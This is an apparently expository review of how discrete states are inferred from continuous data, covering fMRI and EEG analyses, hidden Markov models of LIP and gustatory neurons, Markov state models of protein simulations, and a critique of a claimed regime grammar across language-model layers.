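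Thresholding can't be the whole explanation, though. For Gaussian signals with the same averages, the covariance before thresholding determines the covariance after it. If the real data and the surrogates have the same averages and covariance before thresholding but different covariance after it, the real data can't be fully Gaussian. The non-Gaussianity could come from brain activity or measurement noise, and it doesn't have to involve discrete states.

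Hosaka and colleagues found a clearer difference in a separate analysis using *Mapper*, a method that groups similar scans into nodes and links nodes that share scans. For 100 people, the graphs from real data had several clusters and more highly connected nodes, while the surrogate graphs had one homogeneous cluster. Real fMRI data therefore contain structure that linear Gaussian models lack and that the energy landscape doesn't capture. But Mapper doesn't use the order of the scans either, so its clusters aren't direct evidence of switching.

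The researchers also compared only one-step transitions, so longer paths through the basins might still differ from those linear noise produces. They add that fMRI may be too noisy to reveal nonlinear switching even if it occurs, and suggest looking for it in animals with less noisy methods, such as calcium imaging.

### What linear statistics can still reveal

Linear dynamics can contain real information about a brain. In the seven-region network, the energy landscapes of different samples had an average correlation of only 0.48, well below the match between a sample and its own surrogate. The surrogates therefore preserve much of what distinguishes one sample from another, because each has the covariances of the people in its sample. A landscape that a linear model reproduces is better understood as a summary of those covariances than as noise, and the covariances may reflect how the regions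 are connected.

Microstate statistics can likewise help to distinguish patients from controls, including new patients, even if no discrete states produce them. The results so far are mixed. Haydock and colleagues list many studies in which transition probabilities differed between groups, but also two that found no significant differences in pairwise transitions between people with Alzheimer's disease, people with mild cognitive impairment and healthy controls. In another study, durations and transition probabilities did not separate rest from stress, but a recurrent network trained on the label sequences correctly identified the condition 63% to 73% of the time.

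Where the statistics come from matters more when researchers try to explain such a difference. People with Alzheimer's disease often have slower EEG rhythms, which would make each label last longer and the next one easier to predict. Von Wegner and colleagues did find that patients' labels were easier to predict when they included repeated labels. The patients' altered syntax might then only reflect a slower wave. Comparing the label statistics with simple measures of the continuous signal, such as its main frequency, would show whether the labels add information.

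Haydock and colleagues propose a change of this kind, in which researchers keep the EEG as a continuous path through the space of maps and place the microstate templates in the same space. The duration of a microstate becomes the time the path spends closest to its template, and syntax becomes a description of how the path moves among the templates. An analyst could then check whether two visits to microstate A follow similar paths, and whether the exact map at the end of a visit helps predict the next label. If it does, the label has grouped together maps that differ in what tends to follow them.

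The clustering doesn't justify their further suggestion to think of the templates as attractors, points that draw the signal towards them. A template is an average of many maps, and in the two-pattern field the path passes all four templates without slowing at any. To show that a template attracts the signal, a study would have to find that the path slows near it or returns to it after a disturbance.

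## Hidden Markov models of neurons that may step or ramp

Neuroscientists also look for discrete states in neural firing, often with hidden Markov models (HMMs) and similar methods, but these methods can fit steps to activity that rises smoothly.

### Fitting and decoding

Suppose a neuron fires an average of 2 spikes per time bin in a low state and 6 in a high state, with Poisson-distributed counts, and stays in the same state from one bin to the next with probability 0.9. A count of 4 has probability 0.134 in the high state and 0.090 in the low state, so taken alone it gives a 60% probability that the neuron is in the high state. If the neuron was certainly in the low state in the previous bin, the high state has weight 0.1 × 0.134 and the low state 0.9 × 0.090, and the probability of the high state drops to 14%.

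Fitting software repeats this calculation along the whole recording. Let $\alpha_t(j)$ be the joint probability of all the counts up to time $t$ and of state $j$ at time $t$. Then

$$\alpha_t(j) = p(x_t \mid j)\sum_i \alpha_{t-1}(i)\,T_{ij},$$

where $T_{ij}$ is the probability of moving from state $i$ to state $j$. Adding up the final values of α gives the *likelihood*, the probability of the whole recording under the current parameters. A similar pass backwards in time lets later counts revise the probabilities of earlier states.

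The researcher usually knows neither the firing rates nor the transition probabilities. The *expectation–maximization* algorithm starts from a guess at both and computes how probable each state is in each bin. It then sets each state's rate to the average count, weighted by those probabilities, and updates the transition probabilities from the expected number of transitions. It repeats both steps until the likelihood stops rising. The algorithm can stop at a poor solution, so researchers run it from many starting guesses.

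*Decoding* the recording means finding either the most probable state in each bin or, with the Viterbi algorithm, the most probable path through the whole recording. Both methods return discrete labels whatever the neuron was doing. The state probabilities can change gradually, but a 50% probability of the high state means the rate is equally likely to be 2 or 6, not that it is 4. The model cannot represent a rate that rises smoothly through 4.

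### Why more data can mean more states

The researcher also has to choose the number of states. Extra states never lower the best achievable likelihood, so most researchers use a criterion that penalizes them. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) is

$$\text{BIC} = -2\ln L + p\ln T,$$

where $L$ is the likelihood, $p$ the number of parameters and $T$ the number of readings. The model with the lowest value wins.

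Consider a straight ramp that rises by four standard deviations of the noise over $T$ readings. An HMM with $K$ states can approximate it as a staircase with $K$ equal levels. The average squared distance between the ramp and the staircase is $(4/K)^2/12$, in units of the noise variance. If each new state adds two parameters, its level and its probability of leaving, then apart from a constant

$$\text{BIC}(K) \approx \frac{4T}{3K^2} + 2K\ln T.$$

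The best staircase has about 3 levels for 100 readings, 6 for 1,000 and 11 for 10,000. The misfit grows in proportion to the amount of data while the penalty grows only with its logarithm, so the number of states never settles. (This leaves out the cost of timing each switch, which hardly changes the numbers.)

BIC can also choose too many states when the system really has a few. Pohle, Langrock and colleagues (2017), in *Selecting the Number of States in Hidden Markov Models*, simulated animals that alternate between a state with short movements and a state with long ones. For each of several scenarios, they generated 100 data sets of 5,000 movements and fitted standard HMMs with two to five states. The table gives the percentage of data sets in which each criterion chose two states, the correct number. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) replaces BIC's penalty with $2p$, and the integrated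 completed likelihood (ICL) favours states that overlap little.

| What the fitted model got wrong | AIC | BIC | ICL |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 37 | 100 | 100 |
| outliers in 0.5% of readings | 0 | 30 | 58 |
| too many long movements in one state | 0 | 0 | 26 |
| distribution of visit lengths | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| slow drift within each state | 0 | 5 | 100 |

BIC chose three states in all the other cases. The extra state makes up for whatever the model leaves out. For example, if a single model state can't match the distribution of movements in one real state, two model states with different distributions can match it together. In an ordinary HMM, the most common visit length is a single step, but additional states can reproduce real visits with a different typical length. With slow drift, the extra states divide up a continuous range, as they do on the ramp.

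ICL did well mainly because the two simulated states were easy to tell apart. Pohle and colleagues show that it does much worse than BIC when real states overlap, as resting and foraging might. They doubt that any formal criterion can reliably give a sensible number of states, and recommend combining the criteria with knowledge of the system and checks of the model's fit. They add that extra states do no harm if the aim is only to forecast.

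### Steps or ramps in area LIP

In a well-studied experiment, a monkey watches a cloud of moving dots and reports its judgment of their overall direction by looking at one of two targets. Researchers record from neurons in the lateral intraparietal area (LIP), each of which responds when the monkey plans to look at a particular place. Averaged over many trials, a neuron's firing rate ramps up before the monkey chooses the target in that place and down before it chooses the other target. The usual explanation is that the neurons add up noisy evidence until it reaches a bound.

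An average ramp doesn't require a ramp on any single trial, though. If the rate jumps from $r_0$ to $r_1$ at a random time, the average is

$$\bar r(t) = r_0 + (r_1 - r_0)\,F(t),$$

where $F(t)$ is the share of trials in which the jump has happened by time $t$. This share rises smoothly when jump times vary.

Latimer, Yates and colleagues (2015), in *Single-trial spike trains in parietal cortex reveal discrete steps during decision-making*, fitted two models to the spikes of 40 LIP neurons that had strong choice-related responses and ramped on average. In the ramping model, the firing rate follows a random walk whose constant drift depends on the strength and direction of the motion, until it reaches an upper bound. In the stepping model, a close relative of an HMM, the rate starts at an intermediate level and jumps at most once, to a high or a low level. The motion affects when the rate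 jumps and in which direction.

They compared the models with the deviance information criterion (DIC), which balances fit against complexity and accounts for uncertainty in the parameters. The stepping model did better for 31 of the 40 neurons. They counted a DIC difference of more than 10 as strong evidence, which they found for stepping in 25 neurons and for ramping in 6.

Two other results supported the stepping model. It explained 40% of the changes in the variance of the spike counts, while the ramping model predicted them worse than a constant would have. The direction of the inferred step also predicted the monkey's choice better than the spike count did, although the model was not given the choices.

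Latimer and colleagues also aligned the trials to the inferred step times, and the average firing rate became nearly flat on either side of a sharp jump. They acknowledged that this can't rule out ramping. Fitting a step model tends to place the step where the spike count happens to change, so aligning trials to the fitted steps can make even a noisy ramp look more like a step.

### What the ramping model left out

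Shadlen, Kiani and colleagues (2016), in *Comment on "Single-trial spike trains in parietal cortex reveal discrete steps during decision-making"*, argued that the comparison was unfair. The monkey watched the dots for 500 to 1,000 milliseconds but probably used only part of that time. Its behaviour was consistent with adding up evidence for about 70 to 310 milliseconds, and it could have started at a different moment on each trial. The stepping model allowed the change at any time, while the ramping model required every ramp to start at the same time. The stepping model would therefore fit short ramps with variable starts better than the ramping model would.

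They also cited experiments in which monkeys could respond as soon as they were ready. LIP activity on slow trials didn't stay neutral until just before the response, as it would if the neurons stepped only once the decision was over. In other experiments they cited, the evidence came as a series of shapes, and LIP neurons changed their rates by graded amounts after each shape. Later shapes had as much effect as earlier ones, which is hard to explain if many neurons have already made their only step.

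In *Response to Comment on "Single-trial spike trains in parietal cortex"* (2016), Latimer and colleagues answered that these points didn't affect their finding that stepping described most of the spike trains better than the standard ramping model did. This finding is narrower than the claim that the neurons step. Both sides could be right if the standard model represented ramping poorly.

Zylberberg and Shadlen (2016), in *Cause for pause before leaping to conclusions about stepping*, found a flaw in the ramping model. It had an upper bound but no lower one, so a rate with a strong downward drift kept falling until it was close to zero. Real LIP neurons often level off at about 10 spikes per second. Under the ramping model, these late spikes are very unlikely, whereas the stepping model's low level can be set to 10 spikes per second.

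They tested this by simulating neurons that ramped exactly as the model assumed. The DIC correctly favoured ramping in all but one of the simulated data sets. When they added a constant 10 spikes per second, the DIC strongly favoured stepping, even though the underlying random walk was the same. Latimer and colleagues had checked their method on simulated ramps, but those simulations came from the same ramping model and so contained almost none of the late spikes that caused the error.

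The original neurons show the same pattern. Of the 9 whose inferred low level was under 2 spikes per second, 5 favoured ramping, compared with 4 of the other 31. Zylberberg and Shadlen also reanalysed 16 neurons from an experiment in which monkeys chose when to respond, 12 of which had favoured stepping. They removed spikes at random to bring the low level down. Five neurons then switched from stepping to ramping and one switched the other way, raising the number that favoured ramping from four to eight.

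The variance result has a similar explanation. The ramping model produced an average that levels off above zero by mixing trials at the upper bound with trials near zero. This mixture made the predicted variance grow over time, while the real variance fell.

Zylberberg and Shadlen changed the data, whereas Zoltowski and colleagues (2019) extended the models in *Discrete Stepping and Nonlinear Ramping Dynamics Underlie Spiking Responses of LIP Neurons during Decision-Making*. They first allowed spike counts to depart from the Poisson distribution in both models, and the stepping model was still the better fit for more neurons. They then gave the ramping model a baseline above zero and a firing rate that levels off as the latent variable grows. The improved ramping model accounted for about as many neurons as the stepping model did.

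But the improved model often fit the data by using a very noisy random walk. With enough noise, a random walk can cross its whole range within a few time bins, which looks much like a step on a single trial. Zoltowski and colleagues conclude that many neurons fit each description well and that the two may be less distinct than their names suggest.

Adding a baseline and a curved output to the continuous model was therefore enough to change the result for many cells, while the stepping model stayed much the same. A result that favours discrete states over one continuous model can't exclude other continuous models.

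Dopaminergic signals show the same ambiguity. *Slowly evolving dopaminergic activity modulates the moment-to-moment probability of reward-related self-timed movements* classified signals recorded before mice made a self-timed movement, and found that a ramp fitted better in about half the trials and a step in the other half. The researchers favoured ramps on other evidence, including the relation between when the signal crossed a threshold and when the mouse moved. If the signal ramps, this relation should change with the height of the threshold, because a ramp crosses higher thresholds later, whereas a step crosses them all at once.

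### One continuous model for both

A more flexible approach treats steps and ramps as two cases of the same continuous model. A latent variable $x$ moves over a landscape $\Phi(x)$, drifting downhill while noise pushes it around:

$$dx = -D\,\Phi'(x)\,dt + \sqrt{2D}\;dW$$

Here $D$ sets the strength of the noise, $dW$ is a random Gaussian increment, and the firing rate depends on $x$. *Learning non-stationary Langevin dynamics from stochastic observations of latent trajectories* gives the landscape for each account of decisions. A constant slope makes the activity ramp. Two barriers, one on the way to each choice, hold the activity near its starting point until noise carries it over one of them, which looks like a step. The researcher can then estimate the landscape's shape instead of choosing between two fixed models.

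This flexibility also means that a model can predict data well and still have the wrong landscape. Researchers usually choose the version of a model that best predicts data held back from the fitting. Genkin and Engel (2020) studied this practice in *Moving beyond generalization to accurate interpretation of flexible models*, using artificial spike data from known landscapes. Many versions predicted the held-back data equally well but had different landscapes, and some of the best predictors had features that the true landscape lacked. An extra barrier, for example, hardly reduces predictive accuracy if it barely changes the spikes.

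They recommend fitting the model separately to two samples of the data and keeping only the features that appear in both fits. A barrier that comes from noise in one sample is unlikely to appear in the same place in the other. This doesn't protect against an error that affects every sample, such as a missing baseline.

Making models more flexible can improve their predictions but make it harder to identify the right model. *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (2025) showed this with twenty models of how people choose the odd one out among objects. The models predicted people's choices better on average when researchers had more freedom to adjust each model's features to fit those choices. But when one of the models had generated the data, the same freedom made it harder to tell which one.

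More recent work doesn't limit the options to steps and ramps. *The dynamics and geometry of choice in the premotor cortex* (2025) applied the landscape approach to recordings from two monkeys that judged whether a checkerboard had more red or green squares. The inferred landscape sloped almost steadily towards the correct choice and had a barrier on the way to the wrong one, so it matched neither the stepping model nor the ramping model.

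*Transitions in dynamical regime and neural mode during perceptual decisions* (2025) uses a model that combines continuous accumulation with a single discrete change. Rats heard clicks on both sides and chose the side with more. In the model, a latent variable $z$ adds up the evidence until it reaches a bound at $B$ or $-B$. Each neuron has one weight that relates its firing to $z$ before $z$ reaches the bound and another afterwards, and all the neurons switch weights together. Clicks that come after the inferred switch have little effect on the rat's choice.

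### Recording many neurons at once

Latimer and colleagues had noted that recordings of single neurons couldn't show what the population does. If each neuron steps at a different time within the same trial, the population can still ramp. Steinemann, Stine and colleagues (2024), in *Direct observation of the neural computations underlying a single decision*, recorded from many LIP neurons at once and found that their combined activity on single trials behaved like a drifting random walk. This is good evidence that the population represents accumulating evidence continuously, but individual neurons could still be stepping at different times.

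In *Behavioral demands organize a decision process into distinct yet coordinated neural representations*, Zylberberg and Shadlen (2026) start from accumulation to a bound, which remains the standard account of LIP, and ask how LIP activity changes when monkeys report the end of a decision separately from its content.

### Sudden changes in taste cortex

The evidence for discrete changes is stronger in the gustatory cortex, which processes taste. Jones, Fontanini and colleagues recorded groups of neurons in rats and fitted HMMs in which each state is a set of firing rates across the group (*Natural stimuli evoke dynamic sequences of states in sensory cortical ensembles*, 2007). Each taste produced its own reliable sequence of states, but the timing of the changes varied from trial to trial.

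These sequences were visible only in neurons recorded at the same time. Combining neurons from different trials would preserve each neuron's average response but destroy any shared timing. Independent fluctuations in single neurons therefore can't explain the sequences. A smooth change shared by the whole group still could, so it matters how abrupt the changes are.

Sadacca, Mukherjee and colleagues (2016) studied the later part of the response, when firing reflects how much the rat likes the taste, in *The Behavioral Relevance of Cortical Neural Ensemble Responses Emerges Suddenly*. This part of the signal ramps up over about half a second when trials are averaged from the moment the taste arrived, but it jumps suddenly across the group of neurons when trials are aligned to the onset of the corresponding HMM state. Because this alignment could have exaggerated the jump, they compared it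 with the output of a standard ramping model of decisions and found that the real signal was more like a step.

The timing of the jump also predicted when the rat would act on the taste. Rats expel bitter liquids with a mouth movement called gaping, and the jump came before gaping even though the time of the jump varied widely across trials. The HMM was fitted to the neural activity without using the mouth movements, so this link is independent evidence that the inferred times are meaningful.

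Mukherjee, Wachutka and Katz (2019) then disrupted the gustatory cortex for half a second at different points in the response, in *Impact of precisely-timed inhibition of gustatory cortex on taste behavior depends on single-trial ensemble dynamics*. The disruption delayed gaping if it came before the jump on that trial, but not if it came after. Knowing the state thus helps predict the effect of an intervention. There would be no particular reason to expect this if the model had merely fitted discrete states to an arbitrary ramp.

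These experiments are evidence for a rapid, coordinated change in activity that matters for behaviour, but they don't establish that the activity is constant before and after the change. A variable that moves quickly over a barrier in a continuous landscape would give similar results. The number of states is also less certain than the jump, because an HMM can divide gradual changes between jumps into extra states.

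## Protein simulations, where discretization is tested as part of the method

Chemists who simulate proteins also divide continuous motion into states, but they routinely check whether the division distorts the motion. A *molecular dynamics* simulation computes the forces on the atoms and moves them in tiny time steps, producing a path through a space with thousands of coordinates. Folding and other large shape changes are rare on that timescale, so researchers want a simpler model that predicts them.

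### From simulated shapes to a matrix

A *Markov state model* is a transition matrix between groups of similar protein shapes. The researcher clusters the shapes, chooses a *lag time* τ, and counts how often a protein in group $i$ is in group $j$ a time τ later, whatever it does in between. Dividing each count by its row total gives $T(\tau)$, and the $n$-th power of $T(\tau)$ predicts the protein's probability of being in each group after $n$ lags, given its starting group.

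The simulations can be much shorter than the changes they help to predict, because the matrix combines many short movements. In *Markov-Type State Models to Describe Non-Markovian Dynamics*, a 300-microsecond simulation of the small protein HP35 gave very similar results after the researchers cut it into 10,000 pieces of 30 nanoseconds each. But the full simulation included many foldings, so the pieces had unusually good starting points.

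### Why a barrier helps

Raising the matrix to a power assumes that the labels form a first-order Markov chain, which binning usually prevents. Metastable states, such as energy valleys separated by a high barrier, can make the assumption nearly true, because a protein's point of entry hardly matters by the time it leaves. Aristoff, Webber and Zuckerman (2026), in *Markov state models revisited*, write the requirement as

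$$t_{\text{relax}} \ll \tau \ll t_{\text{exit}},$$

where $t_{\text{relax}}$ is the time the system needs to settle inside a region and $t_{\text{exit}}$ is the time it then takes to leave. According to *Two mathematical tools to analyze metastable stochastic processes* (2012), the error depends on whether the process settles before it leaves. If it does, the remaining time in the region follows an exponential distribution and is independent of where the process goes next, as in a Markov chain.

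A lag that is too short causes errors even when the barrier is real. In *Markov models of molecular kinetics*, Prinz, Wu and colleagues (2011) follow particles that start in one of two energy valleys. After 250 steps, 5% have crossed to the other valley. The matrix for that lag predicts 9.5% after 500 steps, but the correct figure is 8.8%. The prediction is too high because particles that have just crossed easily fall back, as with the median split, but the matrix gives them the same chance of returning as particles that have spread through the new valley.

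A longer lag gives them time to settle but skips over brief visits. Aristoff and colleagues warn that for a real protein, there may be no single lag long enough for them to settle and short enough to catch brief visits.

### Two checks and a worked example

Suppose many copies of a system start with too many in one region and too few in another. The imbalance shrinks as the copies mix. An *eigenvector* of the transition matrix is a pattern of imbalance that keeps its form while shrinking, and its *eigenvalue* λ is the factor by which it shrinks in one lag. The corresponding *implied timescale* is

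$$t(\tau) = -\frac{\tau}{\ln \lambda(\tau)}.$$

If the labels form a Markov chain, λ falls exponentially with the lag τ, and the implied timescale $t$ is the same at every lag. The first check is therefore to recompute the matrix at longer lags and see whether the implied timescales level off.

The second check, the *Chapman–Kolmogorov test*, compares a prediction with a direct count:

$$T(\tau)^n \approx T(n\tau).$$

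A chain of eight positions used by Aristoff and colleagues makes a good test case. At each step, a walker moves left, moves right or stays, with probability 1/3 each, and at the ends it stays instead of moving off. We can label the first four positions L and the last four R, though no barrier separates the two halves. For comparison, we can add a barrier by reducing the chance of stepping between positions 4 and 5 from 1/3 to 1/300 and adding the difference to the chance of staying.

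Because the halves are symmetric, the eigenvalue is twice the self-transition rate minus 1. Without the barrier, a walker in L stays there with probability 11/12, so λ is 5/6 and the implied timescale at a lag of one step is 5.5 steps. The table gives the values for longer lags and for the median split of the AR(1) process at φ = 0.9.

| Lag | No barrier | With barrier | AR(1), median split |
|---|---|---|---|
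| 1 | 5.5 | 600 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 8.0 | 601 | 3.9 |
| 5 | 11.2 | 604 | 5.5 |
| 10 | 13.9 | 606 | 6.7 |
| 20 | 16.1 | 608 | 7.8 |
| True slowest timescale | 19.2 | 610 | 9.5 |

With the barrier, the estimate is within 2% of the true value at the shortest lag. In the other two cases, it keeps rising as the lag increases and is still too low when the lag exceeds the true timescale. The check therefore detects the binned noise that easily passed the shuffling test.

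The Chapman–Kolmogorov test gives the same result. If a walker starts at a random position in L without the barrier, the one-step matrix predicts a 0.513 chance of finding it in L after 20 steps, but the true chance is 0.645. With the barrier, the predicted chance after 600 steps is 0.684 and the true chance is 0.687. Making the standard error as small as that difference would take about 20,000 independent walkers.

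Prinz and colleagues point out that the test is informative only at times longer than the lag and shorter than the slowest relaxation. After a few hundred steps without the barrier, for example, the prediction and the true chance would both be 0.5, because even a bad partition gives the correct long-run frequencies. Prinz and colleagues also note that constant implied timescales don't prove the Markov property, since the eigenvectors would have to be constant too.

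### What limits the error

Sarich, Noé and Schütte (2010), in *On the Approximation Quality of Markov State Models*, proved an upper bound on the error. Let $E(n)$ be the largest possible difference between the true and predicted distributions over the groups after $n$ lags. Then

$$E(n) \le \min\left\{2,\; (m\delta + \eta)\left[\sqrt{m}\,(n-1)\,\delta + \frac{\eta\,(1-\eta^{\,n-1})}{1-\eta}\right]\right\}\lambda^n.$$

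Here $m$ is the number of slow processes of interest and λ is the eigenvalue of the slowest. Each process has an *eigenfunction*, the continuous counterpart of an eigenvector, and δ is the largest error from replacing one of these functions with its average within each group. The quantity η equals $e^{-\tau\Delta}$, where Δ is the difference in decay rate between the slowest process and the fast ones that the researcher ignores. The proof assumes that the full system is Markov and meets some further conditions, which reversible processes satisfy if they mix well enough. It does not cover errors from limited data.

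A suitable finer partition reduces δ and a longer lag reduces η, so together they can bring the bound as close to zero as desired. In the worked example, δ is 0.42 without the barrier and 0.011 with it, because the barrier makes the slow eigenfunction nearly constant on each side.

Where the extra bins go matters more than how many there are. Prinz and colleagues tried four partitions of a two-valley landscape that runs from 0 to 100, with the barrier at 50, and found the lag at which the slowest timescale came within 3% of the truth:

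| Partition | δ | Lag needed, in steps |
|---|---|---|
| 2 bins, cut at 50 | 0.011 | about 2,000 |
| 2 bins, cut at 40 | 0.047 | longer than the slow process itself |
| 10 equal bins | 0.0023 | about 1,500 |
| 6 bins, cuts from 40 to 60 | 0.0017 | about 500 |

The six-bin partition does best because it has narrow bins near the barrier, where the eigenfunction changes fastest. A particle soon leaves those bins, so they aren't metastable. Prinz and colleagues conclude that, contrary to earlier practice, the most metastable partition doesn't give the most accurate model.

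With enough narrow bins and enough data, even the AR(1) process would pass both checks. Passing them justifies the matrix's predictions but doesn't show that each bin is a state of the system.

A large gap between the slow timescales and the rest is better evidence for metastable states. With the barrier, the slowest timescale in the worked example is 610 steps and the next is 4.6, which indicates two long-lived regions. A modest gap can occur without a barrier. The two slowest timescales in the example are then 19.2 and 4.6 steps, a ratio of 4.2. For an AR(1) process the ratio is exactly 2, since its eigenvalues are 1, φ, φ² and so on.

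Prinz and colleagues also tested a short peptide, using three clustering methods and 10, 100 or 1,000 clusters. At long lags, the two slowest timescales were about 25 and 10 nanoseconds in every version. The researchers then grouped 1,000 clusters into six metastable sets, and a model with a lag of 2 nanoseconds predicted, within statistical error, how long the peptide stayed in each set over the next 100 nanoseconds. These results are much stronger evidence than a transition matrix from one partition, because the timescales did not depend on how they drew the cluster boundaries.

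The same procedure can give a negative result. In *Probing the Nanosecond Dynamics of a Designed Three-Stranded Beta-Sheet*, clustering produced five supposedly metastable states, but the shapes within each state were very different. The relaxation rates showed no large gap at any lag from 8 to 240 nanoseconds, so the researchers reported failing to find well-separated states.

Limited data make all these judgements harder. *Uncertainties in Markov State Models of Small Proteins* (Kozlowski and Grubmüller, 2023) describes insufficient sampling as a notorious problem, particularly for larger molecules. *A critical perspective on Markov state model treatments of protein–protein association* (He, Paul and Roux, 2021) found that different combinations of simulation methods and measurements used for clustering can significantly affect a model's quality.

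### Correct timescales, wrong paths

A model can pass the standard checks and still misrepresent the route from one shape to another. *What Markov State Models Can and Cannot Do* (2021) compared well-validated models of protein folding with the simulations they were built from. The models accurately reproduced correlations that decayed more slowly than the lag. But they reliably reproduced path-based quantities, such as the average time to first reach a given state, only if visits to the states lasted longer than the lag.

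Long visits aren't sufficient, though. Aristoff and colleagues group their eight positions, with no barrier between them, into four neighbouring pairs. Visits to a pair last three to six lags on average, and the matrix gives the correct long-run frequency of 1/4 for each pair. But it predicts that getting from the first pair to the last takes 36 lags on average, and the true average is 60.

The error comes from where walkers are within a pair. In the long run, a walker in the third pair is equally likely to be at position 5 or 6, but among walkers that have come from the first pair and not yet reached the last, position 5 is twice as common. Only those at position 6 can move on at the next step, so the chance that a walker from this group in the third pair moves on is 1/9, not the 1/6 in the matrix.

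They solve this with two matrices. One describes the long-run behaviour, and the other describes only trajectories going from the starting state to the target, which return to the start once they arrive. With unlimited, correctly weighted data, these matrices give the exact average passage time for any partition and lag, even if the labels don't have the Markov property. An accurate passage time is therefore not evidence that the groups are real states.

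Aristoff and colleagues doubt that a few hundred strictly Markov states could describe a whole protein. They cite a study that found 138 local energy minima in a chain of just three amino acids, so each state in a protein model must contain many such minima.

### Looking for metastable states in EEG

Allefeld, Atmanspacher and Wackermann (2009), in *Mental States as Macrostates Emerging from EEG Dynamics*, applied the chemists' method to 71 minutes of EEG from a person with frequent short epileptic seizures. They divided the space of voltages at 19 electrodes into 32,768 small cells and counted transitions between them. To choose the number of metastable states, they ordered the timescales from slowest to fastest and computed the ratio of each to the next:

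$$F(k) = \frac{t_k}{t_{k+1}}.$$

The first timescale is infinite because the long-run distribution never decays. A large $F(k)$ for $k$ of 2 or more suggests $k$ metastable states. Because $F(k)$ is a ratio, it doesn't depend on the unit of time. In a simulation with four valleys, $F(4)$ was the largest, at 5.02.

For the original EEG voltages, the method suggested three states, with $F(3)$ = 2.15. During seizures, the labels switched rapidly among all three, following the rhythm of the EEG. Allefeld and colleagues therefore replaced the voltages with the direction and strength of the dominant oscillation, which change more slowly. The largest ratio then became $F(2)$ = 4.23, and the two states matched normal activity and seizures, apart from short lapses.

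The gap alone is weak evidence, since the chain without a barrier has almost the same ratio. The match with the seizures is more convincing, because the algorithm ran without information about when they occurred. But the states depended almost entirely on the strength of the oscillation. When the researchers removed differences in strength, the largest ratio fell to 1.21 and no clear number of states remained. A simple threshold on strength might have worked nearly as well. The researchers also chose this patient because they expected two clearly distinct states, so the result doesn't show that ordinary EEG has such states.

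### Choosing a partition by how well it predicts

Finer bins can't remove memory that comes from a missing variable. If a recording contains a particle's position but not its velocity, two particles at exactly the same point may be about to move in opposite directions. Costa, Ahamed and colleagues (2021), in *Maximally predictive states*, address this by combining $K$ successive measurements into one longer vector before they divide the space into $N$ cells. They then compute the entropy rate of the cells, here per unit of time:

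$$h(N,K) = -\frac{1}{\delta t}\sum_{i,j}\pi_i P_{ij}\ln P_{ij},$$

where $\delta t$ is the time between measurements, $\pi_i$ is the long-run frequency of cell $i$ and $P_{ij}$ is the probability of moving from cell $i$ to cell $j$.

Using more cells captures finer detail and raises the entropy rate, so they increase the number of cells, $N$, until the rate stops rising for lack of data. Including more past measurements makes the next cell easier to predict and lowers the entropy rate, so they increase the number of measurements, $K$, until the rate stops falling.

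For a simulated particle moving between two valleys, adding a second position, which gives information about velocity, sharply lowered the entropy rate. For the chaotic Lorenz system, twelve successive values of one variable, recorded every 0.01 seconds, were enough to match the entropy rate computed from all three variables.

This procedure chooses cells that predict the next measurement, whether or not the system has metastable states. To look for metastable states, Costa and colleagues recompute the matrix at longer lags and examine the implied timescales. They avoid very long lags because sampling noise then stops the eigenvalues from shrinking, which makes every timescale grow in proportion to the lag. At an intermediate lag, they use the slowest eigenvector to divide the cells into two groups that the system rarely moves between.

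## Regimes read from the layers of language models

Researchers studying language models have often published a state grammar before testing the partition behind it, whereas chemists test a partition before they trust its transition matrix. A transformer language model passes each token (a word or part of a word) through a stack of layers, and every layer adds an update to the token's activation. Labelling some measure of the activation after each layer gives a sequence of symbols, with depth in place of time. In July 2026, the independent project LIMEN announced that such sequences follow a universal grammar.

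### The reported grammar

LIMEN studied seven small models: DistilGPT2, GPT-2, OPT-125M, Qwen2.5-0.5B, Llama-3.2-1B, TinyLlama-1.1B and Phi-1.5. A typical path began in regime B ("exploration"), moved to A ("stabilization") and ended in D ("decision"). Phi-1.5, however, kept alternating between B and A through its whole depth. Regime A followed itself with a probability of about 0.91, so LIMEN called it a strong attractor. Seven transition motifs appeared in every model, though the announcement lists only B→B, B→A, A→A and A→D.

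LIMEN also suggested that a direct jump from B to D might be an early sign of hallucination or faulty reasoning. It reported no test of this idea and asked readers whether they had seen such jumps.

The announcement doesn't explain how a layer gets its label. The abstract of the linked preprint, *A Runtime Trajectory Dynamics Framework for Large Language Models*, also doesn't explain this. It names five categories of logit distribution but gives no thresholds. (Logits are the raw scores that a model turns into next-token probabilities.) A forum summary of the same work by LIMEN's author, *Cross-architectural runtime probability dynamics in transformer LLMs*, lists the inputs as entropy, concentration on the top candidates, competition between the top two, and spread over tokens above 1% probability. It mentions a "standard threshold rule" but doesn't state it.

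The letters also have different meanings in the two places:

| Letter | Preprint | Grammar |
|---|---|---|
| A | hidden turbulence | stable processing |
| B | surface branching | exploration |
| C | committed, no bifurcation | not mentioned |
| D | full bifurcation zone | final decision |
| E | stable | not mentioned |

LIMEN may have redefined the letters between the announcement and the preprint, but the announcement alone calls D the bifurcation regime in one passage and the final decision in another. The preprint reports that one D follows another less than 4% of the time in every model where D appears, which is odd if D is the decision a model settles on. The story of exploration, stabilization and decision therefore depends on names that LIMEN hasn't shown to be accurate.

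The announcement links a second preprint, which *Geometric Dynamics of LLMs* presents as an audit of an older LIMEN measure. In *Four Dynamical Regimes in Large Language Models*, Bosange Batuli (2026) had multiplied the size of each token-to-token movement by its change of direction, then divided the largest product by the average. Bosange Batuli used this ratio to sort ten models into bands. Ratios from 2.27 to 2.92 were "adaptive", for example, and those above 4.42 were "chaotic".

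Such a ratio depends on how long the model runs. If the products were independent draws from an exponential distribution, the ratio would average 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n over n tokens, which is 2.7 for 8 tokens and 4.5 for 50. The same source would therefore be labelled adaptive in a short text and chaotic in a longer one. When the audit extended the work to 17 models, they no longer fell into the clean families but formed a continuous spectrum with only two robust pairs.

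### How drift produces a one-way path

Suppose a measure falls steadily through 24 layers, and fixed thresholds put the first 4 layers in regime B, the next 16 in A and the last 4 in D. The path is B→A→D, without returning to an earlier regime. The next layer is in the same regime for 3 of the 4 B layers and 15 of the 16 A layers.

In general, a path that spends m consecutive layers in a regime and then leaves for good makes m transitions out of those layers, of which m − 1 lead back to the same regime. The self-transition rate is

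$$T_{AA} = \frac{m-1}{m} = 1 - \frac{1}{m}.$$

If every path eventually leaves A, a 0.91 rate of staying in A from one layer to the next requires an average run of about 11 layers. The seven models have between 6 and 24 layers, with an average of 16.6, so A would have to fill about two thirds of the average model. If half the paths remain in A through the last layer, an average run of six layers is enough.

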